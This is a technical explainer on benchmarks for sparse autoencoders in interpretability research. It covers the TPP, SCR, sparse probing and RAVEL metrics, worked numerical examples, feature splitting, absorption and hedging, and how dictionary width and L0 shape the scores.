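The style latent has the largest effect on the probe's total, but it raises the total equally for everyone, so it doesn't help identify dentists. The formula needs the second factor to give this latent a score of zero.

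Because the decoder and the probe are both linear, the attributions of all the latents add up to the gap between the probe's average total on dentists and its average total on everyone else, apart from any part of the gap that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Each attribution is one latent's share of that gap, so the ranking, unlike the one in sparse probing, doesn't depend on how the SAE scales its latents.

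TPP deletes the N latents with the highest signed attributions, whereas SCR ranks latents by absolute value. A latent with a negative attribution works against the probe, for example by being more active on dentists but lowering the total. Deleting it would tend to improve the probe. Karvonen and colleagues explain that for TPP they want only latents that actively contribute to the class. The printed formula doesn't quite guarantee this. The legal latent in the table fires on attorneys and never on dentists, but its attribution is positive because both factors are negative. If TPP deleted it as a "dentist" latent, the attorney probe would probably get worse.

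N has no obvious value, because nobody knows how many latents a good dictionary should use for a concept. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues raised N until different SAEs had significantly different scores, found that larger models needed a larger N, and deleted up to 50 latents in their main results. In SAEBench they focused on 20, which they consider a practical number for a person to inspect.

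### Deleting them

Suppose $L$ is the set of N chosen latents. TPP sets them to zero, decodes the rest, and adds back the reconstruction error, the difference between the original activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it. The reconstruction then cancels out, leaving

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in L} z_i\, d_i$$

The new activation is therefore the original one minus the chosen latents' contributions. Without this correction, the probes would also lose accuracy wherever the SAE reconstructs activations badly, and the score would include that loss as if the deletion had caused it. However, if the SAE is a poor dictionary that missed some of the information about dentists, the correction leaves that information in the activation, which helps the dentist probe stay accurate.

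Suppose the dentist probe gives a biography a total of 1.5 and so outputs "yes". The teeth latent has a value of 3.0 in this biography, and the health care latent has a value of 2.0. Deleting both subtracts $0.5 \times 3.0 + 0.3 \times 2.0 = 2.1$ from the total, leaving −0.6, so the probe now outputs "no". The deletion has little effect on the attorney probe's accuracy if the two latents are inactive in attorneys' biographies, or if their directions are nearly perpendicular to that probe's weights.

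Karvonen and colleagues prefer zeroing latents to steering them, which means pushing them to chosen values. Steering a few important latents can change a model's behaviour even when many other latents also carry the concept. Zeroing is a stricter test of completeness because it removes the concept's influence only if the zeroed latents include all those that carry it.

TPP doesn't retrain the probes after deleting the latents, so it measures how much the existing probes relied on those latents. A new probe might still identify dentists from what remains.

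### From accuracies to a score

With five classes, TPP deletes five sets of latents in turn and tests all five probes after each deletion. This produces 25 accuracies. In five cases the deleted latents and the probe belong to the same class, and in the other 20 they belong to different classes. If $A_j$ is the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ on untouched activations, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after the deletion of the latents for class $i$, the score is

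$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

The first term is the average targeted loss, which should be large if the deleted latents capture the concept completely. The second is the average untargeted loss, which should be near zero if the concepts are isolated from one another.

A made-up example with three classes shows the arithmetic. Each number is the drop in a probe's accuracy, so 0.20 means a drop of 20 percentage points.

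| Latents deleted | Dentist probe | Attorney probe | Filmmaker probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Attorney | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Filmmaker | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The targeted losses on the diagonal are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, with a mean of 0.15. The six untargeted losses have a mean of 0.03. TPP is $0.15 - 0.03 = 0.12$.

The formula in the SAEBench paper has the opposite sign. It subtracts the accuracy before the deletion from the accuracy after it, so the example would come out at $-0.15 - (-0.03) = -0.12$, and a better dictionary would have a more negative score. But researchers report positive scores, and the SAEBench code counts a fall in accuracy as positive, so higher scores are better. For example, the code's output for an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is in a results file from April 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and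 data. At N = 20 the file lists a targeted loss of 0.279, an untargeted loss of 0.170 and a total score of 0.108, which is the targeted loss minus the untargeted loss, up to rounding.

The formula in SAEBench takes a mean, but at least one text version of the 2024 paper has "max" in both places, possibly because of a transcription error. The results file supports the mean. It lists targeted losses of 0.416, 0.397, 0.400, 0.479 and 0.459 for the five professions at N = 20, and the group's figure is their average, 0.430. A maximum would also make little sense in the printed formula. Accuracy changes are written as negative numbers, so the maximum is the smallest loss, and one probe that lost no accuracy would be enough to bring the untargeted term to zero.

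### Equal scores from unequal damage

TPP is a difference between two averages, so it doesn't show how large they are. Suppose a second dictionary has targeted losses of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, with a mean of 0.35, and untargeted losses of 0.20, 0.25, 0.22, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.22, with a mean of 0.23. Its TPP is also 0.12. The other probes lost a fifth as much accuracy as the targeted ones in the first dictionary, but about two thirds as much in the second. Someone who wanted to remove one concept without affecting the rest would prefer the first dictionary, while someone who mainly wanted to remove the concept might prefer the second.

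The results on Hugging Face contain a real case of this within one SAE. At N = 20, its scores for the two datasets are almost the same:

| Dataset | Targeted loss | Untargeted loss | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.430 | 0.320 | 0.110 |
| Product reviews | 0.127 | 0.021 | 0.106 |

The largest losses in the file suggest that half the test texts belong to the target class. If so, a perfect probe reduced to guessing would lose 0.50 in accuracy. For biographies, deleting 20 latents therefore nearly destroyed the targeted probes, but the other probes lost more than half as much accuracy. For reviews, most probes still worked, and the small loss in accuracy fell mainly on the targeted ones. The two scores are nearly equal, although the biography result is mainly a failure of isolation and the review result is mainly a failure of completeness.

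The file numbers the professions instead of naming them, but the numbers appear to follow SAEBench's alphabetical list, which would make the fourth one dentist. Deleting the 20 latents selected for that profession's probe lowered its accuracy by 0.479 and the accuracy of the other four probes by 0.299 on average. The difference, 0.180, is the best score of the five professions, even though the other probes also lost a lot of accuracy.

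Different SAEs can also get the same score from different losses. A second results file on Hugging Face, for an SAE on layer 24 of the same model, lists a targeted loss of 0.109 and an untargeted loss of 0.016 when N is 2. The layer 12 SAE has losses of 0.141 and 0.048, so both SAEs score 0.093. Because the files list the two losses separately, researchers who publish TPP scores could easily report both losses with the score.

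### The optional language-model judge

SHIFT relied on people to decide what each latent represented, whereas attribution only identifies latents that affect a probe. TPP could therefore give a dictionary credit for latents that damage the right probe but mean nothing to a person. To check for this, Karvonen and colleagues added an optional filter to the 2024 versions of both tests, using the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

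For each latent, the judge receives the five passages that activate it most, out of 10,000 samples of web text, and the tokens that the latent makes the model more likely to produce. It rates how closely the latent relates to each concept from 0 to 4. Karvonen and colleagues noticed that the judge often gave related latents a 0, so they counted any score of 1 or more as a relation. This threshold is lenient, since their instructions define a 1 as a latent with no directly related examples and at most a distant connection through single tokens.

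They compared the judge's ratings with their own hand labels on 60 examples and adjusted its instructions where the two differed. Agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 for professions and 0.44 for gender, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They considered anything above 0.4 reasonable. Because they tuned the instructions to fit these labels, agreement on new latents could be lower.

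The filter changed the comparison between SAEs fairly little. Scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.88 for TPP and 0.81 for the automated version of SHIFT. Karvonen and colleagues left the judge out of SAEBench to avoid its cost and possible biases, and reported that the latents chosen by attribution generally matched the intended concepts even without it.

The 2024 paper reports one clear exception: an SAE with random, untrained weights did relatively well on TPP without the judge. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to its density, as about 9,000 of its latents were active at a time in a space with only 2,304 dimensions. With so many active directions, attribution can presumably select some that line up with a probe by chance. Scores with and without the judge began to agree once training had made the SAE sparser, so the unfiltered score is least trustworthy for very dense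 dictionaries.

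## What can each score detect, and what does it miss?

Sparse probing uses only an SAE's encoder. A high score shows that the activity of a few latents correlates with whether a text is about, say, dentists. It doesn't show that those latents' decoder directions have anything to do with dentists. TPP also uses the decoder, so a good score requires both halves of the SAE to work. However, it measures the effect of ablating latents on a trained probe, not on the language model's output.

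### Two broken dictionaries

Chanin demonstrated the difference by deliberately damaging an SAE from Gemma Scope, which has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 125. One control keeps the encoder but shuffles the decoder's directions among the latents, so a latent that fires on text about dentists might now add the direction for semicolons. The other has random weights and a firing threshold tuned to give the same L0.

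| Test | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 ± 0.004 | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.744 ± 0.008 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 ± 0.029 | 0.004 ± 0.008 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 ± 0.025 | −0.002 ± 0.039 | −0.002 ± 0.001 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 ± 0.004 | 0.290 ± 0.002 | 0.291 ± 0.002 |

Each score is an average over three random seeds, followed by the spread. To save computing time, Chanin ran sparse probing and SCR on only some of the usual datasets, so these scores can be compared with one another but not with scores from the full benchmark.

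Shuffling the decoder has no real effect on sparse probing scores because the procedure never uses the decoder. An SAE that is useless for reconstructing or editing activations can therefore get the same score as a working one. The sae-probes score is also 0.881 with or without shuffling.

The random dictionary's 0.744 is more surprising. If guessing scores about 0.5, random weights achieve about two thirds of the intact SAE's improvement over guessing. A likely explanation is that each random latent measures the activation along a random direction. Activations for dentists' biographies differ on average from those for other biographies along some direction. With 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best match should have a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with that direction. That signal is weak, but averaging over the tokens of a text reduces the noise, and the selection rule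 favours latents whose averages differ. A sparse probing score of 0.75 may therefore be very weak evidence of what training achieved. Other studies have found random baselines that match trained SAEs.

TPP falls almost to zero for both controls. The untrained SAE that scored relatively well on TPP in the 2024 paper was far denser than this random one.

Chanin describes the falls in TPP, SCR and RAVEL after shuffling as "well outside reseed noise". That is clearly right for SCR and RAVEL, but the table doesn't support it for TPP. The fall is 0.042 and the intact SAE's spread is 0.029. Chanin's own formula for the smallest reliable difference between two averages is

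$$|\Delta|^* = t \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$$

where $s$ is the spread between seeds, $S$ is the number of seeds per SAE and $t$ is a multiplier that allows for how roughly a few runs estimate the spread. With $s = 0.029$, $S = 3$ and $t = 2.78$, the threshold is 0.066, well above the observed fall.

The fall is probably still real. Chanin also ran TPP on the intact SAE with five seeds and got an average of 0.037 with a spread of 0.015. That average is 0.033 above the shuffled version's, or about four standard errors. We would also expect a fall, because shuffling makes the deletions subtract directions unrelated to the concept. But at N = 10, only about 0.04 separates a widely used SAE from one with a shuffled decoder, which leaves little room to rank the SAEs in between.

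### Checking the model's own answers

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so lowering the probe's accuracy may not change the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on two versions of Pythia-1B, one fully trained and one with its initial random weights. The SAEs for the random model had higher TPP scores, even though that model cannot use concepts such as "accountant". They caution that the two sets of scores are not comparable, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. That is a good reason not to rank the models by TPP, but the result still shows that an SAE can have a good TPP score even when the model doesn't use the concepts.

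RAVEL tests the model's answers directly. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a set of questions about attributes of things, such as the country, continent and language of a city. The SAEBench version works like this for Paris and Tokyo:

1. Run the model on prompts that mention each city, and encode the activation at the last token of the city's name.
2. Copy the values of some latents from Tokyo to Paris. A mask, trained on 7,000 examples, determines which latents to copy for each attribute.
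3. Decode the edited latents and put the result into the model in place of the original activation.
4. Let the model complete sentences about Paris. If the edit targeted the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

The Cause score is the share of cases in which the targeted attribute changes as intended. The Isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The final score is their average:

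$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac12(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

An edit that does nothing would get a Cause score near 0 and an Isolation score near 1, because the test uses questions that the model already answers well. Its final score would be about 0.5, so 0.5 is a more useful reference point than 0. Copying the whole activation has the opposite problem, since it changes every attribute at once. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that includes RAVEL's questions about cities, reports that this baseline fails completely. Huang and colleagues' SAE, trained on Llama2-7B, scored 48.6 percent on unfamiliar entities and 46.8 percent on unfamiliar prompts, which is no better than leaving the model alone. They used a linear probe to choose latents, while SAEBench trains its mask on the editing task, which may partly explain why the Gemma Scope SAE scores higher, at about 0.70.

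The shuffled SAE's RAVEL score of 0.290 is well below 0.5, so shuffling must have damaged answers that should have stayed the same. SAEBench doesn't add the reconstruction error back in RAVEL, because doing so slightly lowered scores. The shuffled decoder therefore replaces the activation with an unrelated vector, and this failed reconstruction probably causes much of the drop in the RAVEL score. TPP does add the error back, so the drop in its score has a different cause.

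RAVEL covers fewer kinds of concept than TPP, because it needs facts that the model can state. SAEBench uses only cities and Nobel laureates.

### How well do edits to a probed concept work?

Research outside the SAE literature gives some idea of how far to trust edits based on probes. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) edited BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. In a sentence such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". They edited the model's information about whether the subject was singular or plural, then used separate probes to measure completeness, which is how fully the edit changed the reading for the subject, and selectivity, which is how little it changed the reading for the other noun. They define reliability as the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low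 if either one is low.

| Method | What it does to the concept | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches its value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches its value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes it | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes it | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

These results are for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the gap between them comes from the kind of edit. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal fails because an English subject is always singular or plural. Every sentence therefore produces an activation with one value or the other, so the checking probes were never trained on anything like the result of a removal.

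TPP also removes a concept, while RAVEL switches its value, but TPP's removal need not be equally incomplete. Most latents are at zero on most tokens, so an activation without the dentist latent may look like an ordinary activation from a text about someone else. But Canby and colleagues trained the probes that guided their edits and the probes that checked them on different data. TPP uses the same probe for both jobs, so its targeted loss may exaggerate how much of the concept has been removed.

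Canby and colleagues also fed the edited activations back into BERT. More reliable edits generally disrupted its choice of verb more, mainly because they were more complete. This is some evidence, from one grammatical task, that probes can stand in for behavioural tests. However, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a powerful edit may cause collateral damage, which makes it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to the intended concept. RAVEL's Isolation score checks for such damage, but only to the attributes it includes.

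### Splitting, absorption and hedging

A dictionary can divide concepts badly even when its encoder and decoder work. Three known patterns of bad division affect sparse probing and TPP differently.

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary uses several narrower latents for a concept that has one latent in a smaller dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". A probe for "starts with L" improved markedly when it could read two latents instead of one. They don't consider such a split necessarily a problem, because both latents are easy to find and a user might prefer them separate.

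Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma Scope SAE, the researchers found a latent that fires on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short". A second latent, which fires on variants of "short", adds some of the "starts with S" direction. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" probe as the main latent's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the second latent's direction, deleting that latent no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

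The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, for "starts with S" and "short". If each direction has its own latent, both latents fire at strength 1 and the penalty is proportional to 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them can produce the same sum by firing at strength $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, which makes the penalty smaller. The general "starts with S" latent then only has to fire on the other words that start with S.

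Feature hedging mixes correlated concepts into one latent because the dictionary is too narrow to give each concept its own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied it with a one-latent SAE and two perpendicular features. In one example, feature 1 occurs alone 30 percent of the time, both features occur together 10 percent of the time, and feature 2 never occurs alone. If the latent represents only feature 1, the average squared error is 0.10, all from failing to reconstruct feature 2. If the latent's direction includes about 0.3 units of feature 2 for each unit of feature 1, the error falls to 0.07, so training favours the mixture. When two features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative amount of the second.

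Widening an SAE's dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption worse. In tests on Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with up to 65,536 latents still showed some hedging.

The likely effects on the scores, compared with an ideal dictionary, are as follows:

| Pattern | Accuracy at k = 1 | TPP at small N | TPP at large N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Lower | Lower if the concept has more than N pieces | Mostly recovers |
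| Absorption of the tested concept by narrower latents | Somewhat lower | Lower | Mostly recovers |
| Absorption of a broader concept by the tested one | Little change | May be higher | Little change |
| Hedging | Little change, or slightly higher | Lower | Stays lower |

The imaginary dictionary with ten dentist latents was a case of splitting. With $m$ latents instead of ten, and half the texts positive as before, a probe that reads $k$ of them has an accuracy of

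$$\frac12 + \frac{k}{2m}$$

When a concept is split across two latents, sparse probing accuracy is 75 percent at k = 1 and 100 percent at k = 2. TPP with N = 20 deletes both latents, so the split barely changes its score. If the concept were split across 40 latents, TPP would remove only half of it.

As an example of absorption, suppose a latent for orthodontists has absorbed the dentist direction, so the general dentist latent does not fire on the word "orthodontist". A probe that reads only the dentist latent may miss some orthodontists. But that latent can still fire on "teeth" elsewhere in the biography, so averaging over tokens may hide the problem. If TPP deletes only the dentist latent, the orthodontist latent still adds the dentist direction, and the dentist probe still outputs "yes". With a larger N, TPP should also delete the orthodontist latent, because attribution takes account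 of what each latent adds.

Absorption can also raise a dictionary's TPP score. Suppose the dentist latent has absorbed the health care direction, and the general health care latent does not activate on dentists. Deleting the dentist latent then removes two cues that the dentist probe relies on, but leaves the cues for nurses intact. This selective effect would raise the score, even though the health care latent has an unexplained gap.

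As an example of hedging, suppose the dentist latent includes a negative amount of the attorney direction. The encoder has the same mixture, so the latent activates even less on attorneys' biographies, which could make it a slightly better dentist detector. But deleting the latent on a dentist's biography removes that negative amount, which adds some of the attorney direction to the activation. The attorney probe may then misclassify the biography as an attorney's. Deleting more latents doesn't undo this, because the mixture is inside the dentist latent itself.

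### Concepts that occur together in the data

Two concepts can also be hard to distinguish because the test data don't separate them, even if the dictionary does. Suppose half the biographies in a set are of nurses, and 90 percent of the nurses are women, compared with 40 percent of the other people. A latent that fires exactly when the person is a woman identifies nurses with 75 percent accuracy. A dictionary with no latent for nursing could therefore score 75 percent at k = 1.

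TPP has the same weakness. The nurse probe learns from the same biographies, so it is likely to treat "she" as evidence for "nurse". Attribution then selects latents that represent women, and deleting them makes the nurse probe less accurate. If the other professions have similar numbers of men and women, their probes have little reason to use gender and should stay accurate. TPP would then score the deletion as a clean removal of "nurse", even though the deleted latents represented gender.

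Balancing the data helps if the second concept has labels. For their checking probes, Canby and colleagues chose a subset of sentences in which the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were independent. Bias in Bios has gender labels, so researchers could balance gender across its professions. They can't balance a cue that nobody has labelled, such as a writing style common among nurses.

### Whose categories do the tests reward?

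More fundamentally, both tests measure agreement with human labels rather than with the model's own categories, as the clinical latent shared by dentists and nurses in the earlier example suggests. When designing tasks on synthetic data, Chanin assumes that some human concepts combine several features. For example, the model might represent "is the letter L" with two features, one for capital L and one for lowercase l. If so, a dictionary that finds both features will do worse at k = 1 than one that merges them, so sparse probing ranks the less accurate description of the model higher.

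RAVEL provides some evidence that such mismatches exist. Huang and colleagues could not cleanly separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, though they could separate its language from its continent. All five methods that learned from labels had difficulty with the same pairs, which suggests that the overlap is in the model. The overlap may even be sensible, since someone who believed that Paris was in Japan might reasonably doubt that Parisians speak French. RAVEL, however, counts an edit as successful if it changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan and leaves its answer for the language as French.

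Karvonen and colleagues reply that an evaluation should measure properties practitioners care about. Someone who wants to remove gender from a classifier for job applications needs latents that match the ordinary meaning of gender, even if the model divides concepts differently. They also acknowledge that label-based tests examine only a fraction of a dictionary's latents.

This reply justifies using the tests to measure how useful a dictionary is for the labelled concepts, but not treating a high or low score as evidence of whether the dictionary has found the model's own features.

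Comparison with a method that learns from the labels can help explain a low score. For RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues trained such a method on Gemma-2-2B, and it scored 0.87, while the Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.70. Better separation than the SAE achieved was therefore possible, though the remaining gap between 0.87 and a perfect score may be due to overlap in the model itself. Researchers could set a similar ceiling for TPP by using the labels to find the best directions to delete. A dictionary that scored 0.05 would be poor if the ceiling were 0.40, but quite good if it were 0.06.

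## How do the scores depend on dictionary size, sparsity and the number of latents?

Sparse probing and TPP scores depend on three counts of latents that researchers choose: the dictionary's width, its L0, and the number of latents that sparse probing may read (k) or TPP may delete (N). The smaller Gemma Scope dictionary in earlier examples has a width of 16,384 and an L0 of about 125, and N is usually 10 or 20.

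The notation makes these counts easy to confuse. In TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, k is the set number of latents kept active, so "BatchTopK, k = 50" gives the SAE's L0, not the number of latents in a sparse probe. Karvonen and colleagues also write K for the number of latents deleted.

Width and L0 determine how often the average latent fires. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents with an L0 of 20, the average latent fires on one token in about 3,300, or about once in every 27 biographies of 120 tokens. With an L0 of 640, it fires on one token in about 100, or about once per biography. The latents that a test selects are not average, but this 32-fold difference is large enough to matter for tests that use only a few latents.

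### Width

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B at SAEBench's three widths, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, averaging each design's results over L0 values from 40 to 200. Wider dictionaries reconstructed activations better, and a language model could describe their latents more accurately. But absorption got worse, and SCR at a fixed N fell for most designs. The TPP and SCR scores of the public Gemma Scope dictionaries also fall as width grows from 16,000 to a million latents, on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

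Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, followed individual latents as dictionary width increased, using a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate Lily latent had absorbed that case. They also measured splitting on Gemma-2-2B, with BatchTopK dictionaries of 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. They added latents one at a time to a probe for a word's first letter and counted each one that raised F1 by more than 0.03. The average was three latents per letter.

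Splitting and absorption of this kind should lower a wider dictionary's scores when k and N are small. Chanin's scores for the two Gemma Scope dictionaries compared earlier, with about 16,000 (16k) and 65,000 (65k) latents, only partly fit this account. On the original version of sparse probing, the wider one trails by 0.034 at k = 1 and by 0.019 at k = 5, as splitting would predict. On sae-probes, the two are level at k = 1 and the wider one is slightly behind at k = 5 (0.800 against 0.806), which is the opposite of the predicted order. The wider dictionary's lower score at k = 1 on the original version may therefore have more to do with that version's 35 tasks, 15 of which seem to concern professions, than with width in general.

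The deletion tests show a more consistent difference:

| N | TPP, 16k | TPP, 65k | SCR, 16k | SCR, 65k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.215 | 0.114 |
| 10 | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| 20 | 0.069 | 0.045 | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| 50 | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.220 | 0.157 | 0.347 | 0.364 |
| 500 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.302 | 0.351 |

The TPP gap at N = 10 is about as large as the reseed noise, but the gaps for N ≥ 50 are much larger than the noise. The two dictionaries may also differ in L0, which Chanin reports only for the narrower one.

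### Is N = 10 a smaller intervention in a wider dictionary?

Ten latents are 0.06 percent of the 16k dictionary but 0.015 percent of the 65k one. Karvonen and colleagues gave this in a December 2024 post as one reason it is unsurprising that narrower dictionaries do better at a fixed N.

The argument is weaker than it looks because most latents in either dictionary have nothing to do with dentists. If the 49,152 extra latents all represented new subjects, deleting ten dentist latents would do the same damage in both. The share of latents deleted matters only if the extra latents split concepts that the smaller dictionary already had, which is feature splitting. The two explanations are therefore largely compatible, and it is more useful to ask how much splitting there is.

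The table allows a rough comparison at equal shares of deleted latents. Deleting 5 latents from the 16k dictionary and 20 from the 65k one removes 0.03 percent of each. The wider dictionary then scores higher on both TPP (0.045 against 0.022) and SCR (0.263 against 0.215), so equalising the share reverses the ranking. By interpolation between the rows, the wider dictionary needs an N about 1.6 to 1.8 times as large to match the narrower one's TPP, for N between 5 and 50. This ratio would be one if no concept had split, and four if every concept had split in proportion to width.

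A ratio of that size is plausible. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that when an SAE's width doubles, only a third of the latents in the larger dictionary represent new concepts. The other two thirds represent concepts the smaller dictionary already covered, so the number of latents per old concept grows by a factor of about 4/3. Going from 16k to 65k latents takes two doublings, which gives $(4/3)^2 \approx 1.8$. The close agreement may be luck, since the calculation assumes that all concepts split equally.

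SCR needs a larger correction. The wider dictionary needs about three times as many deletions to match the narrower one at N = 5 or 10, and about five times as many at N = 20. No N in the table brings the wider dictionary up to 0.410, the narrower one's score at N = 50. One possible reason is that selecting all the scattered gender latents also selects some that carry information about profession.

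Karvonen and colleagues tested the share explanation by comparing SCR at the two larger widths for every N from 5 to 500. They report that designs without a hierarchy still did worse at the larger width, and suggest splitting or absorption as the cause. But according to the caption of their figure, the ReLU design (the basic SAE described earlier), which has no hierarchy, also improved with width, so the decline seems to hold for most designs but not all. The December post had compared TopK dictionaries by their best score across four values of N up to 500, and found no clear advantage for the wider ones.

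The Matryoshka SAE provides better evidence against the share explanation. It is the hierarchical design that Bussmann and colleagues introduced, and its training loss (leaving out an auxiliary term) adds up the errors of several nested dictionaries:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. In the largest experiment, $m$ takes the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, so training creates little incentive to switch off a general latent for female words whenever a later Lily latent fires. With an L0 of 40, these dictionaries used one latent per first letter instead of three and had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK.

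In SAEBench, SCR scores for Matryoshka dictionaries generally rise with width, while those for other dictionaries fall. The share of latents deleted can't fully explain that fall, because with N = 20, SCR deletes the same tiny share of any 65k dictionary, Matryoshka or not.

Another possible cause is too little training. Every SAEBench dictionary was trained on 500 million tokens, whatever its width. With an L0 of 80, the average latent activates about 9.8 million times during training in a dictionary of 4,096 latents, but only 610,000 times in one of 65,536. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries may benefit from more training. Too little training is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because the Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained for much longer and their scores also fall with width.

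### L0

TPP scores are highest at an L0 above 400, although earlier work found the most interpretable latents in the usual L0 range of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues did not expect this, especially since SCR, which deletes latents in almost the same way, gives its highest scores between 20 and 200. They hypothesize that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give some evidence for that hypothesis in *Sparse but Wrong*. They built synthetic activations from five features, each present 40 percent of the time, so two were present on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first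 feature. When the correlations were negative, those latents picked up a negative amount of it instead.

This is a form of feature hedging caused by too few active latents rather than too few latents overall. It occurs because mixing features improves reconstruction. In a larger simulation with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, a trained dictionary with an L0 of 5 learned mixtures and had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features with the same L0 had an error of 4.88. An L0 that was too high also produced mixtures but left many latents correct, whereas an L0 that was too low affected every latent.

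Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking for it with the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions,

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

where $h$ is the width. Latents that mix the same features have more similar directions, and in the simulations $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing on the sae-probes tasks was best at about the same point. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B the curve was nearly flat over a wide range of higher values, so the measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which these results suggest is too low.

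Less mixing could therefore explain why TPP improves as L0 rises towards 200. It doesn't easily explain why TPP is best above 400, where probing is already past its peak. In that range, TPP may give denser dictionaries higher scores whether or not their features are better. Latents that fire on more tokens contribute to more of the activations, so deleting 20 of them removes more. An extreme example is the untrained SAE with about 9,000 active latents, which did relatively well on TPP without having good features.

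The best k = 1 sparse probing scores in SAEBench came from ReLU dictionaries with 65k latents and an L0 above 200, even though ReLU did worse than the other designs on most of the suite's measures. Averaging over tokens may partly explain this, since it favours latents that stay active throughout a text.

These results make it risky to compare dictionaries with different L0 values. If a new design has a higher TPP score and a higher L0, the L0 alone could account for the improvement. Similarly, in the Gemma Scope comparison above, if the 65k dictionary is sparser than the 16k one, its lower TPP score may be partly due to sparsity rather than width.

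Comparisons also need to match L0 at several values, because the method that scores better can change with L0. *Aligned Training* (2026) compares a new training method with standard training on SCR, using 65k dictionaries. On Gemma-2-2B, standard training is slightly better up to an L0 of about 110. Above that, the new method is better, and its lead grows with L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that JumpReLU and BatchTopK behave much alike at low L0, but JumpReLU is much better at sparse probing at high L0. They suspect this is because JumpReLU can learn a separate firing threshold for each latent.

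Karvonen and colleagues advise training several SAEs with L0 values from 20 to 200, along with baselines trained in the same way, and comparing the resulting curves. Comparing curves also helps because researchers can't always train an SAE to an exact L0. Only the TopK family lets them set L0 directly. For other designs, they adjust the strength of a penalty and may miss their target. However, researchers who follow this advice will not test the L0 range where TPP scores are highest.

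### Choosing k and N

SAEBench's main results use k = 1 for sparse probing and N = 20 for SCR and TPP. Later papers such as *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) use the same settings, but Chanin treats N = 10 as standard. Karvonen and colleagues chose N = 20 with human inspection in mind, and report that the relative performance of the designs is consistent from N = 5 to N = 50.

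By that account, designs should rank in the same order at N = 10 and N = 20, but scores at the two settings can't be compared directly. The 16k Gemma Scope dictionary scores 0.037 on TPP at N = 10 and 0.069 at N = 20. Comparing one paper's result at N = 10 with another's at N = 20 could make the effect of N look like a large improvement.

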